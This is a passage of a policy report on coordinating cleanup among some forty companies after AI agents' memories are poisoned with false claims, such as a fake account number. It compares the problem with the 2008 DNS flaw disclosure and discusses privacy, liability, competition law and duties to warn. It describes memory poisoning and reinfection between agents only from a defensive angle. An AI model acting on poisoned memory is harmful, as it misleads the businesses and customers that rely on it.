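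The group chose a single release date because attackers often study a patch to find the flaw it repairs. If Cisco had released its patch first, it would have exposed Microsoft's customers. The group also chose a repair that hid the exact problem. Each query already carried a random number with 65,536 possible values, and the patch made a second number random, so an attacker had to guess among roughly a billion combinations.

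CERT, a security coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, then had to tell everyone else who made DNS software. Faber (2008) reports in *Responsible Disclosure* that CERT contacted about 150 vendors in two rounds. In the first, it asked whether they had written their own DNS software and gave no details. In the second, it explained the flaw and the timetable by encrypted email. The vendors released their patches on July 8, after 14 weeks of preparation. According to VentureBeat, Kaminsky said that no company had balked at the expense.

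Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate publicly for 30 days, but the details leaked after 13. Attack software was available two days later, and Faber dates the first confirmed attacks to July 30. In *The DNS Vulnerability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that too many people knew the secret for it to last. Still, people at many rival companies had kept it from March to July, which is encouraging for a coordinator who needs a few days of secrecy.

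Operators were much slower than vendors. In Faber's sample of servers on organizations' networks, 62% were vulnerable when measurements began shortly after the release, and 25% still were a month later. *Patching Nameservers in Austria* (Lendl, 2008) found that 62% of the country's busy resolvers remained unpatched on July 27. Large companies did better, and 70% of the Fortune 500 had installed the patch by early August. But in November, *25% Of DNS Servers Still Vulnerable To Kaminsky Flaw* (Claburn, 2008) reported a survey in which one server in four still lacked the fix.

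Some of the delay was reasonable. The patch caused trouble with certain corporate firewalls, and operators had less than two weeks before the leak, while vendors had taken 14 weeks to prepare. Secrecy protected people before the release, but it also made administrators harder to persuade afterward, because they had to decide whether to install the patch without knowing what it fixed.

The forty companies resemble the operators more than the vendors, since each has to do work on its own systems. They would also find secrecy harder, because they can't search for a false account number without knowing what it is. The DNS patch only prevented new poisoning. Nobody had to organize a cleanup of the false answers already saved in resolvers, because those expire by themselves, typically within days. An agent's memories don't expire unless an operator sets an expiry date.

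### Privacy, liability and competition law

An agent's memory may contain employees' health problems, customers' addresses and negotiating positions. Sending it to a coordinator for inspection would create a new privacy risk. In Europe, sending personal data would also need a legal basis under data protection law. The search can usually run inside each company instead. The coordinator needs to know only how many copies were found and where they came from, and could withhold this information from the other participants.

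In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from certain lawsuits when they share threat information under its rules, which include removing irrelevant personal details. It also exempts such sharing from antitrust law. However, a false bank detail may not always count as threat information.

A stopgap keeps these protections in force only until December 11, 2026, and industry groups want them extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Meanwhile, the White House task force is considering how to encourage critical industries to report attacks that use AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*). Companies will probably be less willing to report if they lose their legal protection for doing so.

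The 2015 law does not give similar protection for damage caused by a cleanup. If a shared rule deletes a true notice and a customer's order goes to the wrong address, the customer might blame the company, the maker of the tool or the coordinator. After the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, for example, Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over losses that it put at more than $500 million. The coordinator can reduce its legal risk by supplying search terms and leaving each deletion to the store's owner. The participants should also agree in advance on who pays if the shared tool is faulty.

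Competition law is a smaller obstacle if the companies discuss only the cleanup. In 2014 US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise concerns. But some of the forty companies may be rivals and could use a list of trading partners or a shared price schedule for commercial purposes, so companies should give such lists only to the coordinator. They should also avoid jointly deciding to stop buying from the supplier, which could look like a boycott. Each company can decide for itself when to resume payments.

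### Agents with no known owner

None of this reaches people who run OpenClaw on a home computer if no participant can identify them. Poisoned text produces no distinctive traffic, so an internet provider wouldn't know whom to warn. The framework's developers may not know who is running their software either. They could put a notice in the next update, but people who rarely update would miss it.

Companies can at least keep such agents away from their own systems. The six agencies recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents and denying access to any agent that isn't on it. This would stop an unknown agent from writing directly to the wholesaler's shared folders, but it would not stop a person from emailing a document that the agent had helped to write.

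### Voluntary agreements, contracts and legal duties

A voluntary agreement is the quickest to arrange, and companies can reassure one another by promising to clean up if the others do. It works best among companies that know one another and expect to keep trading. It is weakest at recruiting the last few companies, which matter most in the table above. A fund that pays for their cleanup might bring in some of them, but it can't help with a company that never responds.

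Contracts can reach further because a company may accept a condition to keep a customer. The wholesaler could require trading partners to isolate suspect memory within, say, two days of a confirmed warning, and to report when they have finished. Card networks already use contracts to make merchants follow payment security rules. If the wholesaler trades with a hundred companies, its terms could cover much of the network without a new organization. It has less power over a large supplier that can refuse, and a small repair shop might sign without being able to comply. The terms should therefore include help with the search, and should not punish a company for reporting an infection, since the threat of punishment would encourage it to keep quiet.

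Software and hosting contracts could also require the provider to supply deletion tools, provenance records and a way to restore earlier versions. Customers need these in place before an incident.

Laws could bind companies that refuse to sign any contract, but they are slow to write and usually cover only certain organizations. The EU's NIS2 directive, as adopted in 2022, requires many medium-sized and large organizations in important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. These warnings could help an agency notice that several companies have the same problem. But the directive doesn't require those companies to clean their agents on the same day, and many small businesses aren't covered.

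A general duty to join cleanups would be premature while nobody has measured how fast agents reinfect one another across companies. Lawmakers could start with a duty to warn. A company that finds it has sent poisoned documents to others would have to tell the recipients what the false claim was and which files contained it. This would cost far less than a compulsory shutdown, and it would reach companies that the coordinator doesn't know about, because the sender often has the only list of who received the file.
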